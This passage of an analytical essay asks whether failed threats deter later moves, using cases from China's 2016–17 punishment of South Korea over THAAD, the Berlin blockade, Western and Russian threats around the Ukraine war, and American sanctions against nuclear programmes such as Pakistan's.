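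On 30 October the foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, gave parliament what became known as the *three noes*:

- South Korea was not considering any more THAAD batteries.
- It would not join an American regional missile defence system.
- Its security cooperation with the United States and Japan would not become a military alliance.

The next day the two foreign ministries announced that relations would return to normal. According to Xinhua's *China, ROK agree to bring cooperation back to normal* (2017), the Chinese press release repeated China's opposition to THAAD and listed concerns about the same three subjects. A Chinese spokeswoman said she hoped Seoul would do as it had said.

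South Korean negotiators reported that China had promised a "warmer atmosphere". China had never admitted to any sanctions, so it officially had none to lift, and Seoul could not be sure what it had been promised. The vagueness made the promise a poor assurance, but Stangarone thinks it helped China by keeping South Koreans anxious about what a further step might bring. Snyder and Byun (2018) note in *Business As Usual* that China apparently reimposed its ban on group tours after a summit in December. China did not lift its measures against Lotte until 2019.

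### Did the punishment deter the next steps?

China plausibly gained something from the punishment. The Diplomat's *China and South Korea* argues that by tolerating one battery, Beijing obtained considerable assurances about how far an American ally would go. The Jamestown Foundation calls the result a partial success for President Xi Jinping. Kang spoke after months of losses, and the retaliation began to ease afterwards, so it is reasonable to think that the punishment influenced what she said, though it may not have influenced what South Korea did.

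The main objection is that Seoul had no plans to take any of the three steps. Moon Chung-in, defending the government in *Controversy Over "Three Noes" on THAAD and National Interest*, says that Chinese officials raised four points in informal meetings. South Korea refused to remove the existing battery, the only demand that would have required it to change course. On the other three points, it replied that more batteries weren't feasible, that it had long been building its own missile defence system, and that an alliance with Japan was out of the question while Japan kept its pacifist constitution. Another article in The Diplomat, *Did South Korea's Three Noes Matter?*, adds that no spare THAAD batteries were available at the time.

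The statement was not binding either. Four weeks later Kang told parliament that Seoul had agreed to nothing and had "just repeated and confirmed" its existing position, as Kim Jung-mi (2017) reported in *FM dismisses Chinese media's calls to restrict THAAD operations*. Even so, repeating a policy to a foreign government can make it harder to abandon. A second battery would have been unwelcome to China before October 2017, but afterwards China could also call it a broken promise, and in 2022 China did describe the three noes as a promise.

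The punishment also turned South Koreans against China. Over half of them supported THAAD throughout the dispute, and 72 per cent approved when Moon authorised a temporary deployment in August 2017. China became less popular than Japan, South Korea's former colonial ruler. Moon's government set out to raise South Korea's trade with South-East Asia to the level of its trade with China, and some companies were already moving their investments. Such changes reduce the harm that another punishment would do and increase public support for a government that defies China.

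President Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative, provides stronger evidence of deterrence because he did want another battery. He promised more THAAD systems in his 2022 election campaign, despite what had happened after the first. RAND's *U.S. Cannot Count on South Korea's Yoon to Line Up Against China* (2023) reports that he backed away from this once in office, apparently to improve relations with China. His promise meets the third of the four questions asked of every case, since the challenger had said that he wanted the later move. The fourth is harder to answer, because Yoon may have wanted better relations without fearing another round of punishment, and he may also have had trouble finding a battery or a town willing to host it. His retreat is still the best sign that the events of 2017 were affecting decisions in Seoul five years later.

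### Yoon and the three noes

Yoon's government was much bolder in its statements. In July 2022 his foreign minister, Park Jin, told parliament that the three noes were neither a promise nor an agreement. A Chinese spokesman replied that a new government "cannot ignore past debts", according to Yoo's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Responds to China's 'THAAD 3 No's' Claim*. Park met his Chinese counterpart in Qingdao on 9 August, and both said that THAAD should not stand in the way of better relations.

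The following day China claimed that Seoul had also declared "one restriction", a limit on how American forces used the existing battery. According to Daily Sabah, South Korea has never acknowledged this. Kang had denied any such limit in 2017. By adding the restriction to the three noes, China gave Seoul reason to suspect that keeping to them would only lead to another demand.

American forces upgraded the battery in October 2022. In August 2023 Yoon met the American president, Joe Biden, and the Japanese prime minister, Kishida Fumio, at Camp David. They agreed to hold annual meetings of leaders and ministers, to hold regular military exercises, and to cooperate more closely on missile defence and other subjects. Ernst concludes that South Korea had arguably broken two of the three noes and might be on the way to breaking the third. China protested in its state media but imposed nothing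 like the punishment of 2016. Ernst was writing less than four months after Camp David and could not rule out later retaliation, but in 2016 the first reports of retaliation came within weeks.

Whether this was a failure to deter later moves depends on whose version of the three noes one uses. Ernst describes the third as ruling out three-way security cooperation, whereas Kang had ruled out only a military alliance. On Kang's wording, South Korea had kept at least two of the three, because the upgrade did not add a battery and the annual meetings did not commit any country to fight for another. However, China's 2017 statement had expressed concern about three-way military cooperation in general, and by 2023 there was far more of it than before. Although South Korea had kept to the wording of its statement, it had done much of what China wanted to prevent.

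China's restraint also has more than one possible explanation. Ernst thinks Beijing had learned how determined Seoul was and hoped to slow Seoul's cooperation with Japan because it could not stop it. China may also have remembered that its last punishment made THAAD more popular. Restraint probably damages China's reputation less than it would in the chain-store model, because China can say that nobody has installed a second battery.

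### When the danger changes

South Korea had given assurances about THAAD in March 2015, but less than a year later North Korea's nuclear test led Park to reconsider. Those assurances, like the later three noes, described South Korea's policy at the time. The agreement at Camp David also followed a change in the region. Ernst cites the analyst Victor Cha, who attributes the agreement to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's stance on Taiwan and North Korea's weapons, as well as to Yoon's efforts to improve relations with Japan and Biden's interest in linking America's allies.

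Deterrence can stop working in this way even if the defender's reputation stays the same. New North Korean missiles raise *h*, the loss from holding back, so Seoul may decide to act even though it is as sure as before that China would punish it.

A change of government can have a similar effect, and can also work in China's favour. Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, believes that working with the United States should not damage relations with China, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. During the election campaign, a rival reminded him that he had once said THAAD was there to defend America. If Lee does not ask for a second battery, his decision will therefore be weak evidence of any lasting effect of China's punishment.

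In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Pentagon was reportedly moving parts of the THAAD system from South Korea to the Middle East. President Lee Jae Myung said his government opposed the move but could not fully impose its position (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The Americans needed the parts there, but someone who knew only that they had left South Korea might credit pressure from China, which had spent more than a year trying to get the system removed.

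In November 2026, Lee was still trying to satisfy both the United States and China. He told reporters that he wanted a stronger alliance with Washington, but not at the expense of other relationships, particularly with China (Ji 2026, *Lee rejects alliance-autonomy divide after security reshuffle*). He also acknowledged that China still restricted performances by Korean pop singers, according to UA.News' *Lee says US alliance is compatible with ties to China*. Those restrictions had begun ten years earlier and continued even though South Korea had refused a second battery for nine years.

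## Threats that failed over Berlin in 1948 and Ukraine in 2022

In July 1948, while the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin, the United States sent bombers to Britain, but the blockade lasted another ten months. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States threatened Russia with sanctions and promised Ukraine more arms, but Russia invaded anyway. Neither crisis led to a war between Moscow and Washington, so some writers consider each a partial success for deterrence. In both cases the United States was the defender, the state trying to deter the other. After the invasion Russia became a defender too when it warned Western governments not to arm Ukraine, but they continued to.

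### Did the bombers protect the Berlin airlift?

In 1948 the United States, Britain and France were preparing to turn their occupation zones into a West German state. The Soviet Union responded by cutting the roads, railways and waterways to the western half of Berlin, which lay deep inside its zone. The Western powers supplied the city by air. On 15 July, three weeks into the blockade, the United States announced that it would send sixty B-29s to Britain.

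The historian John Lewis Gaddis counts this as a success because the Soviets did not escalate, for example by shooting down the supply planes. Wilson, who reports this view, calls it another case of moving the goal posts, because he thinks a government that hints at nuclear war wants to end a crisis, not just keep it from getting worse. The blockade did not end until May 1949. But Truman's officials never said what the bombers were for. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes them as a signal that America would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary, which is closer to Gaddis's view. If Gaddis is right, the threat did not fail, so it cannot show that failed threats deter later moves. If Wilson is right, it was a failed attempt at compellence, though it might still have protected the planes.

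The Soviets could have done more against the airlift. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the years when only America had the bomb, notes that they did not even jam Western radars. Their officers kept managing the air routes with Western officials at the Berlin Air Safety Centre. The 1948 newspaper report *Blockade of Berlin* says the Soviets announced night exercises in the air corridors as the B-29s were landing. But few such warnings led to anything dangerous.

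The bombers are a poor explanation for this restraint, because it began before they arrived. The Soviet leadership had already approved new anti-aircraft defences on 30 June, probably because it feared an atomic attack if the crisis got worse. It learned nothing new from the B-29s, which could not carry atomic bombs. Burr, who directs a nuclear history project at the National Security Archive, calls them a "hollow threat". He accepts that the spy Donald Maclean knew enough to tell Stalin how small the American stockpile was.

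A general fear of American nuclear weapons probably did make Stalin careful, though the chapter concedes there is no direct proof of this for the Berlin crisis. But the same weapons had not stopped him from starting the blockade, as Wilson points out in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy in Focus' *Ability of Nuclear Deterrence to Defuse Crises Exaggerated*. Stalin may have started the blockade but let the planes through because of what he would have lost by holding back in each case. He thought a West German state tied to America would be a disaster, but he lost much less by letting the planes through, at least while both sides doubted that an airlift could feed the city.

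Attacking the planes would also have required the Soviets to fire first, whereas the blockade left that decision to the Americans, who didn't want to fire first either. *The Secretary of Defense (Forrestal) to the Secretary of State* (1948) reports that the military chiefs advised against sending armed convoys to Berlin because of the risk of war.

### What the United States threatened before the invasion

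In late 2021 Russia assembled a large army near Ukraine's borders. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), President Biden told President Putin on 7 December that if Russia invaded, the United States and its European allies would impose strong economic measures, give Ukraine more defensive equipment and reinforce NATO members. Axios' *Biden threatens Putin* (2021) quotes Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as saying that Washington was prepared to do "things we did not do in 2014", when Russia seized Crimea.

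The next day Biden said that sending American troops to Ukraine was "not on the table". He explained that America's obligation to defend its NATO allies did not extend to Ukraine (The Washington Times, 2021). When a reporter asked whether Putin had got the message, Biden replied that he was absolutely confident of it (*Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Prior to Departure for Kansas City*).

Putin answered in a call on 30 December, warning that new sanctions could lead to a complete rupture between the two countries, according to WHYY's *Biden talks sanctions, Putin warns of rupture over Ukraine* (2021). On 12 February, twelve days before Russia invaded, Biden warned him again, this time of "swift and severe costs", as the White House's *Readout of President Biden's Call with President Vladimir Putin of Russia* (2022) records.

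The United States and its allies then carried out their threats. They froze roughly 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut several large banks off from the SWIFT payment network, restricted exports of technology and later capped the price of Russian oil. American military aid to Ukraine came to about 66 billion dollars by January 2025. Within weeks of the invasion, the number of American troops in Europe rose from about 80,000 to 100,000.

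Putin may have doubted the threat, since the West had reacted mildly over Crimea, or he may have believed it and invaded anyway. Quillette's *Deterrence After Ukraine* argues that Moscow had judged the sanctions tolerable, and that its real mistake was to expect a quick victory over a weak opponent. If so, Putin expected to gain from the invasion even if the West carried out its threat in full, and making the same threat more believable would not have stopped him.

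Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 does not prove that a tougher American policy would have produced a better result. Critics say that Biden should have kept Putin guessing about American intervention, but Sisson (2023), in *Reflecting on One Year of War*, replies that this might have deterred him, led him to open with a heavier attack, or changed nothing. Duck of Minerva's *Deterrence can never fail, it can only be failed* (2023) similarly doubts that a few more American anti-tank missiles in 2015 or 2016 would have prevented the invasion.

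### Two threats mistaken for one

Meisel (2023) accepts that deterrence failed to stop the invasion but argues that it prevented a wider war. He compares Putin with Japan's leaders in 1941, who also found peace intolerable. They were sure that seizing British and Dutch colonies in Asia would bring the United States into the war, so they attacked the American fleet first. Putin could likewise have attacked the West directly, but he confined the war to Ukraine. Meisel admits that Washington weakened its threat against the invasion by announcing what it would not do, but he thinks the announcement also assured Putin that he did not need to fight NATO.

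The difficulty is that the United States had made two threats, and Russia ignored only one of them.

| | If Russia invaded Ukraine | If Russia attacked a NATO member |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened response | Sanctions and more arms for Ukraine | War |
| Treaty commitment to fight | None | Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all |
| Forces behind the threat | No Western combat troops in Ukraine | Allied armies and nuclear weapons |
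| What Russia did | Invaded | Did not openly attack a member |

The threat of sanctions failed to prevent the invasion of Ukraine, while the separate threat of war had protected NATO's members for decades and would have done so if Biden had never mentioned sanctions. Saying that deterrence first failed and then succeeded can make these sound like one threat with a delayed effect. Meisel attributes Russia's restraint to nuclear weapons and the conventional balance of power. He even suggests that the nuclear balance made the invasion easier, since Putin understood that the West was unlikely to risk nuclear war over a country outside the alliance. Meisel therefore makes a reasonable case that NATO deterred an attack on itself, but he offers no evidence that the failed threat of sanctions deterred anything.

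For Sisson, a strategy of deterrence is over once it fails, and deterring an attack on a NATO member or the use of a nuclear weapon is a separate task. She is right that the strategy is over, but a challenger remembers how the defender behaved. Putin may have found the West's promise to defend Poland easier to believe after seeing the West carry out its economic threats so thoroughly. Showing this would require evidence from Moscow that he had doubted the promise before.

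A wider war was a real possibility. Most Western weapons reached Ukraine through Poland, so Russia had a strong military reason to attack the depots there. On 12 March 2022 a Russian deputy foreign minister called arms convoys legitimate targets, and the next day Russian missiles hit a Ukrainian training base about 25 kilometres from the Polish border. Russia did not attack the depots in Poland. The weapons were as useful a target there as in Ukraine, which suggests that NATO's protection deterred Russia. That protection was incomplete. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down.

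Isolating the effect of the sanctions would require a country that Russia wanted to attack and NATO had not promised to defend. Moldova comes closest. In April 2022 a Russian general said that control of southern Ukraine would open a route to Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova where Russia keeps troops. Russia did not invade Moldova, but its army never got far enough along the Ukrainian coast to try.

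### Russia's warnings against arming Ukraine

According to Quillette, Russia was better at deterring the West than the West was at deterring Russia. As he launched the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would suffer consequences unlike any in their history. Three days later he ordered a higher alert for his nuclear forces. Western governments sent no troops to fight, but Biden had already ruled that out in December. They did send weapons, and they kept sending them after Russia threatened unpredictable consequences in a diplomatic note in April 2022. Three later decisions help show how this failure affected Russia's power to deter the next step.

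| Western step | Russian warning | When the West went ahead | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | January 2023 | Promised in January 2023, with the first arriving in February | Announced that it would put nuclear weapons in Belarus |
| American ATACMS missiles | September 2022 | First used in October 2023, with a longer-range version arriving in spring 2024 | Did not attack the United States |
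| Long-range strikes inside Russia | September 2024 | November 2024 | Revised its nuclear doctrine and fired a new missile at Ukraine |

Ukraine had been asking for Western tanks since the spring of 2022. In January 2023 Britain promised 14. The speaker of the Russian parliament then warned that supplying offensive weapons would lead to a global catastrophe, and three days later Germany and the United States promised tanks too. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had refused to act until Washington did, which suggests he feared exposing Germany alone to Russian anger. But Western officials also worried about fuel, repairs and training, so fear of Russia accounts for only part of the delay.

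Russia did not attack any country that sent tanks. When Putin announced in March that he would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, he complained about the depleted-uranium shells that Britain was sending with its tanks. The West still went further. Biden had refused to send F-16 fighter aircraft on 30 January, but in May he agreed to support training Ukrainian pilots to fly them. Any lesson Western governments drew was probably that they could take the next step too.

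The evidence that Russian threats delayed the supply of long-range missiles is much stronger. In June 2022 the United States began sending Ukraine launchers that could fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres, but supplied only rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres. Sullivan said in July that Biden would not send ATACMS, partly to avoid heading towards a third world war. In September the Russian foreign ministry said that supplying longer-range missiles would cross a red line and make the United States a party to the conflict.

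Washington had ignored Russia's general warning against arming Ukraine, but it then considered and refused a further step, and publicly linked that refusal to fear of a wider war. This answers the third of the four questions and largely answers the fourth. The Pentagon also had few of these missiles to spare, but most claims about later deterrence lack evidence like Sullivan's explanation.

Western governments withheld long-range missiles from Ukraine for more than a year. Britain was the first to send them, supplying Storm Shadow missiles with a range of over 250 kilometres in May 2023, and Russia did not retaliate against Britain. France sent similar missiles that summer. Ukraine fired its first American ATACMS missiles in October, a version that reached about 165 kilometres, and received the 300-kilometre version the following spring, after Russia had begun using North Korean ballistic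 missiles. This sequence suggests that governments learned from one another's experience, much as later entrants do in the chain-store model. However, Russia's use of North Korean missiles also gave Washington a new reason to act.

The formula may explain why Russia's warnings had an effect even though it had not carried out earlier ones. Suppose Washington values sending a missile at 1 and the loss from a nuclear war at 10,000. It should then hold back if it puts the chance of war, p, above about one in 10,000. A long series of empty warnings could lower p a great deal without bringing it below that level, so Russia's arsenal can deter even when its warnings have a poor record. William Burns, the director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022. Russia's army was retreating at the time, which may have frightened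 American officials more than anything its diplomats said about arms deliveries.

### Missiles fired into Russia

At first, Western governments told Ukraine not to fire their missiles into Russia itself. On 30 May 2024, during a Russian offensive near Kharkiv, Biden allowed Ukraine to use shorter-range American weapons just across the border. In August the Ukrainian army crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and President Zelensky said the incursion had shown Russia's red lines to be an illusion. On 12 September Putin warned that allowing long-range strikes would mean NATO countries were at war with Russia.

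Biden waited another two months. The warning may have contributed to the delay, but his defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, also argued that Russia had already moved its bombers out of range. Biden gave permission in mid-November, after North Korean troops had joined the fighting in Kursk. Their involvement, like the North Korean missiles a year earlier, made it harder for him to keep holding back.

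Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles into Russia on 19 November 2024. Putin approved a new doctrine the same day that widened the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Two days later Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, without a nuclear warhead. Putin claimed the right to strike countries that let Ukraine use their weapons against Russia, but did not strike any. Firing one missile at a country already under daily bombardment was weak evidence that he would, because he could easily have done the same if he were bluffing. Ukraine fired more ATACMS into Russia over the following weeks.

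Before returning to the presidency in January 2025, Donald Trump had condemned Biden's decision to let Ukraine fire ATACMS missiles into Russia. In August 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon had been blocking these strikes since the spring. This reversed Biden's policy, but Trump had opposed the strikes before Putin could threaten him over them as president. The reversal also did not last, since Ukraine said in November that it had fired ATACMS into Russia again.

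Trump's decision to withhold Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly more than 1,600 kilometres, from Ukraine is a better candidate for a case of successful Russian deterrence. He was openly considering sending them in October 2025. On 16 October Putin told him by telephone that the missiles would damage relations between their two countries. The next day Trump met Zelensky and held back, saying that the missiles could bring a serious escalation and that America needed its own supply. He also wanted Putin's cooperation in ending the war, and his remarks do not show which of these reasons mattered most. A few days later he imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies, so he was still willing to defy Moscow when the danger seemed smaller.

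Germany withheld long-range missiles for longer than the United States. Scholz refused to send Taurus missiles, which have a range of about 500 kilometres, because he feared they would draw Germany into the war. His successor, Friedrich Merz, had supported sending them while in opposition but had not done so by the end of 2025. By then Britain, France and the United States had all supplied long-range missiles, and Russia had not attacked any of them.

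In January 2026 Russia fired another Oreshnik, at the Lviv region, close to Poland. Russia said the strike was a response to an alleged Ukrainian drone attack on one of Putin's residences, which Ukraine denied. Russia may have meant the missile's target and range to worry European governments, but it did not link the strike to any particular arms delivery, so they had little indication of what they would have to stop doing to avoid another.

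## Sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes

In the late 1970s the United States began cutting off aid to countries that acquired the means to make nuclear weapons. Pakistan lost its aid in 1979 but built a bomb anyway, so the threat failed there. Other governments could watch how the United States treated Pakistan before deciding whether to start programmes. The United States is the defender, Pakistan is the first challenger, and the later moves are programmes that other states might have started.

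### The American laws

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor it had obtained for peaceful purposes. The US Congress responded by targeting uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, the two processes that yield material for a bomb. The Friday Times' *The Nuclear Gospel According to Larry Pressler* reports that the Symington amendment of 1976 and the Glenn amendment of 1977 together banned military and economic aid to any country that acquired or transferred these technologies, or that tested a nuclear device. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required any country without nuclear weapons to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors if it wanted American reactors or fuel.

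The US laws made the threat of punishment more credible by making sanctions the default. A president who wanted to overlook a weapons programme had to find a legal reason or ask Congress for an exception. Any government could also read the laws and see when Washington applied them, whereas China never admitted to its sanctions on South Korea in 2016.

### Pakistan loses its aid twice

Pakistan wanted a bomb before any of these laws existed. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek one after India defeated Pakistan in the 1971 war, and in 1973 he began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant. The American threat to Pakistan was therefore compellence from the start, because it aimed to stop an effort that was already under way.

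Documents from Jimmy Carter's presidency in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) show how unsure Washington was about applying the laws. The officials who wrote a State Department memorandum on Pakistan in June 1977 apparently confused the two amendments. The United States imposed sanctions over the reprocessing plant that year and persuaded France to withdraw from the sale. Meanwhile the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had stolen centrifuge designs in the Netherlands, was buying parts for an enrichment plant. American intelligence had expected Pakistan to use plutonium and did not discover the enrichment project until 1978.

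In March 1979 Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, sternly warned General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto. Pakistan's foreign minister complained of an ultimatum. Carter cut off aid in April, but Pakistan continued its nuclear programme. By September officials at the American arms control agency were writing that most of them were "scratching [their] heads".

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Washington now needed Pakistan. Carter offered 400 million dollars in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials now thought Washington was reconciled to Pakistan having a nuclear weapons capability. In 1981 Congress let President Reagan waive the Symington amendment, and Pakistan received a six-year aid package of 3.2 billion dollars.

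Congress passed another amendment in 1985, named after Senator Larry Pressler. It allowed aid to continue as long as the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, certified this until October 1990, when Bush declined and aid stopped again. The Soviet army had left Afghanistan the year before, so Washington had less reason to be lenient. According to a review in South Asian Voices, Rabia Akhtar, who has written a history of the policy, attributes the change more to a crisis between Pakistan and India in 1990.

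In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, and the United States imposed sanctions within days. Pakistan saw this and tested its own weapons about two weeks later. The United States sanctioned Pakistan too, then waived the sanctions on both countries in September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

### Why the programme went on

Pakistan's fear of India is the simplest explanation. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them* recounts Bhutto saying in 1965 that if India got the bomb, Pakistanis would have to eat grass and get one too. China later gave Pakistan extensive help. Pakistan also received much less American aid in 1979 than in the early 1960s, so losing it did less harm (a lower *c*). After the waiver of 1981, Pakistani leaders had reason to think that Washington would excuse them whenever it needed them (a lower *p*).

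Pakistan may have held back in one respect, by delaying a nuclear test. In January 1979 American intelligence thought Pakistan would probably test a weapon by 1984, but the country waited until 1998. Bell et al. (2023) count deals to keep Pakistan's arsenal out of sight among the successes of American policy. During the 1980s Pakistan had a great deal of aid to lose by testing. But it refrained for almost eight years after Bush stopped that aid, and then tested soon after India did. India's restraint therefore seems to explain the delay at least as well as American threats do.

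### States that never started

Pakistan's example and the overall record of sanctions both make the laws look useless. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a nuclear weapons programme already under way. Sanctions stopped the programme in only three cases (14 per cent).

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that this record does not show the policy's main effect. He attributes this to the selection effect: governments that depend on American support never start a programme if they believe the threat, so sanctions fall mostly on those that can manage without it.

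Suppose a bomb is worth 10 to each of two countries. Sanctions would end American support, which is worth 40 to the first country and 5 to the second. If both think the chance of sanctions is one in ten, the expected losses are 4 and 0.5, so both start a programme. If Congress raises the chance to one in two, the expected losses become 20 and 2.5. The first country gives up the idea, while the second goes ahead and does not stop when it is sanctioned.

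If this reasoning is right, dependence on the United States should make a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but only once the threat is credible. Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested this with data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, measuring dependence by such things as trade, aid and the presence of American troops. He compared the years before and after 1976 and found, as he had predicted, that dependent countries were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons in the later period. Miller notes that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. He finds that the later programmes were all run by inward-looking governments with few ties to the United States.

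The comparison over time is the best part of the study, because many of these countries already depended on the United States in the 1950s and 1960s. But so few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons that the result rests on a small number of decisions.

Miller counts South Korea among the countries that the policy restrained. Its president, Park Chung-hee, began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when he doubted that American troops would stay. Washington warned him that buying a French reprocessing plant would endanger the alliance and the financing of his reactors, and he cancelled the purchase in 1976. In Miller's view, South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes because the United States had not yet made its threat credible, and stopped when they realised they had misjudged that threat. As in the chain-store model, punishment changed the challenger's mind only when the challenger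 had not expected it.

The United States compelled South Korea to stop its nuclear programme rather than deterring it from starting one. Deterrence better describes the following decades, when South Korea had the industry to build a bomb and a hostile neighbour that was building one, but did not restart its programme.

### Did others learn from the punishment?

Miller's results concern the American threat as a whole, so they do not show that any government held back because of what happened to Pakistan. Congress passed the sanctions laws between 1976 and 1978, and Carter cut off Pakistan's aid in 1979. A government that gave up the idea of a bomb in 1980 might have done so because of the laws, the aid cutoff, or the pressure on South Korea and Taiwan.

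Timothy Peterson's 2013 study, *Sending a Message*, comes closer to answering the question, though it covers American threats of economic sanctions in general, not only those over nuclear weapons. Peterson asked how a country threatened by the United States is influenced by what Washington recently did to others that had defied it. According to *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions*, a summary of the study, he recorded whether the targets of threats made between 1971 and 2000 gave in. He then compared their responses after Washington had recently backed down against another country with their responses after it had recently imposed sanctions on one.

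| What Washington had recently done to another country that resisted | How the next target responded | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backed down | Was less likely to give in | Strong |
| Imposed sanctions | Was more likely to give in | Weaker |

The second row suggests that a threat that failed against one country can work better on the next. The evidence for the first row is stronger, however, so a defender may lose more by dropping a threat than it gains by carrying one out. This fits the chain-store model, in which onlookers already expect punishment and so learn much less from it than from a retreat.

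Peterson's result has another possible explanation. A government may back down against one country because it is distracted by a war or an election, and the next target may resist because it can see the same distraction. In that case the second target has learned nothing from the treatment of the first. Peterson's data also cover only countries that Washington had openly threatened, so they leave out those that avoided a dispute altogether, as Miller thinks many would-be nuclear powers did.

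### Treaties, protection and low demand

Many countries that depended on the United States also had its protection and so had less need of a bomb, which could explain their restraint without any sanctions. However, West Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection long before 1976, so protection alone does not explain why dependence began to matter more after that date. The two explanations also overlap, because a country under American protection can be threatened with losing it. South Korea, for example, could keep its American troops only if it gave up the reprocessing plant.

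The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is a more serious rival explanation. In 1963 the American Defense Department predicted that eight more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, for a total of twelve. There are nine today, and Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that most observers give the treaty the main credit for halting the spread. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in a roundtable with Miller (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*), points out that the treaty and the American laws came so close together that a statistical model can hardly separate their effects. Some of the apparent effect of sanctions may therefore be due to the treaty.

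Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the laws were not. He also finds that dependence reduces the chance of a weapons programme even after controlling for treaty ratification. This is good evidence against the claim that the treaty was enough by itself. But the treaty may have needed time to gain members and authority, and it made punishment easier to justify, so the laws might have achieved much less without it.

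Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, brings up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that began restricting sales of nuclear technology in the mid-1970s. Miller doubts that export controls explain the pattern, because they should have hindered both America's friends and its enemies, yet only its friends stopped launching new programmes.

Some countries had little desire for a bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, explain proliferation by the security threats that states face. Brazil, for example, had no enemy that endangered its survival. The restraint of such countries is not evidence that the American threat worked.

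Miller concedes Macdonald's most important criticism, that he has little evidence of what the leaders of these countries were thinking. Miller relied mainly on what governments did, partly because many of the relevant documents are still secret. Taiwan, for instance, may have believed the American threat but hoped to hide its programme, or feared that Washington would abandon it whatever it did. The study therefore answers the third of the four questions fairly well for some states, but answers the fourth only indirectly.

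### What the waivers taught

Jayita Sarkar, the most sceptical of the reviewers, thinks the laws pacified critics in Congress but did little in practice. Washington made exceptions for countries other than Pakistan. Carter approved shipments of reactor fuel to India despite the 1978 act, and Washington kept quiet about a suspected nuclear test in the Indian Ocean in 1979, which South Africa may have carried out with Israeli help. If Peterson is right that governments notice when Washington backs down, the waivers should have encouraged other governments to seek nuclear weapons.

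Yet Miller notes that no country firmly aligned with the United States has begun a weapons programme since the late 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Pakistan's waiver destroyed the threat of sanctions. Other governments may have realised that they could not count on a Soviet invasion of a neighbouring country to make them indispensable. But Pakistan, the country best placed to benefit, probably did learn from the waiver that sanctions might not be enforced.

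*Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) finds that American efforts to dissuade South Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons have only partly succeeded, and that it is unclear how Washington would respond if they failed, because it accommodated Israel and India. South Korea may now be considering those precedents. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, still expects the United States to be able to restrain South Korea and Japan, because they rely on it for their defence. If Washington stopped defending them, they would have more reason to build a bomb and less to lose by doing so.

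### North Korea and Iran

North Korea fits Miller's theory easily, because it had hardly any trade with the United States and designed its plutonium reactor to need little from abroad. It left the NPT in 2003, tested a weapon in 2006 and carried out five more tests by 2017, under increasingly severe international sanctions. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored those sanctions. In September 2025 Kim Jong Un said he would talk to the United States only if it stopped demanding that he disarm. Other governments could conclude that a determined state can outlast sanctions, but few would want to become as poor and isolated as North Korea to do so.

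Iran is a harder case for the theory. American sanctions alone achieved little, but after Europe and others joined in, Iran lost more than it had expected. In 2015 it agreed to limit its enrichment in return for relief. President Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons. It had learned that Washington would impose sanctions but that it could not rely on Washington to lift them. Miller (2019) recommended that governments make relief prompt and meaningful if they want sanctions to remain useful.

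Since then the United States has gone beyond sanctions. It bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and was at war with Iran again in March 2026. Other governments may now expect a weapons programme to bring air strikes as well as a loss of trade, which would make them more cautious. But they can also see that the United States attacked Iran, which had no bomb, but not North Korea, which had several. Miller noted in 2024 that Iraq, Libya and Ukraine were all invaded or attacked after restraining their nuclear ambitions. A leader who fears the same treatment has a larger *h*, the loss from holding back, and may decide that a bomb is worth the punishment.

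Saudi Arabia is the most likely place to look for a deterrent effect, because its crown prince said in 2018 that it would develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did. If Saudi Arabia does not develop one, it may be because it fears losing American protection, or because the war set Iran back so far that Saudi Arabia no longer sees the need.

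## Whether rivals learn from past threats: evidence from many crises

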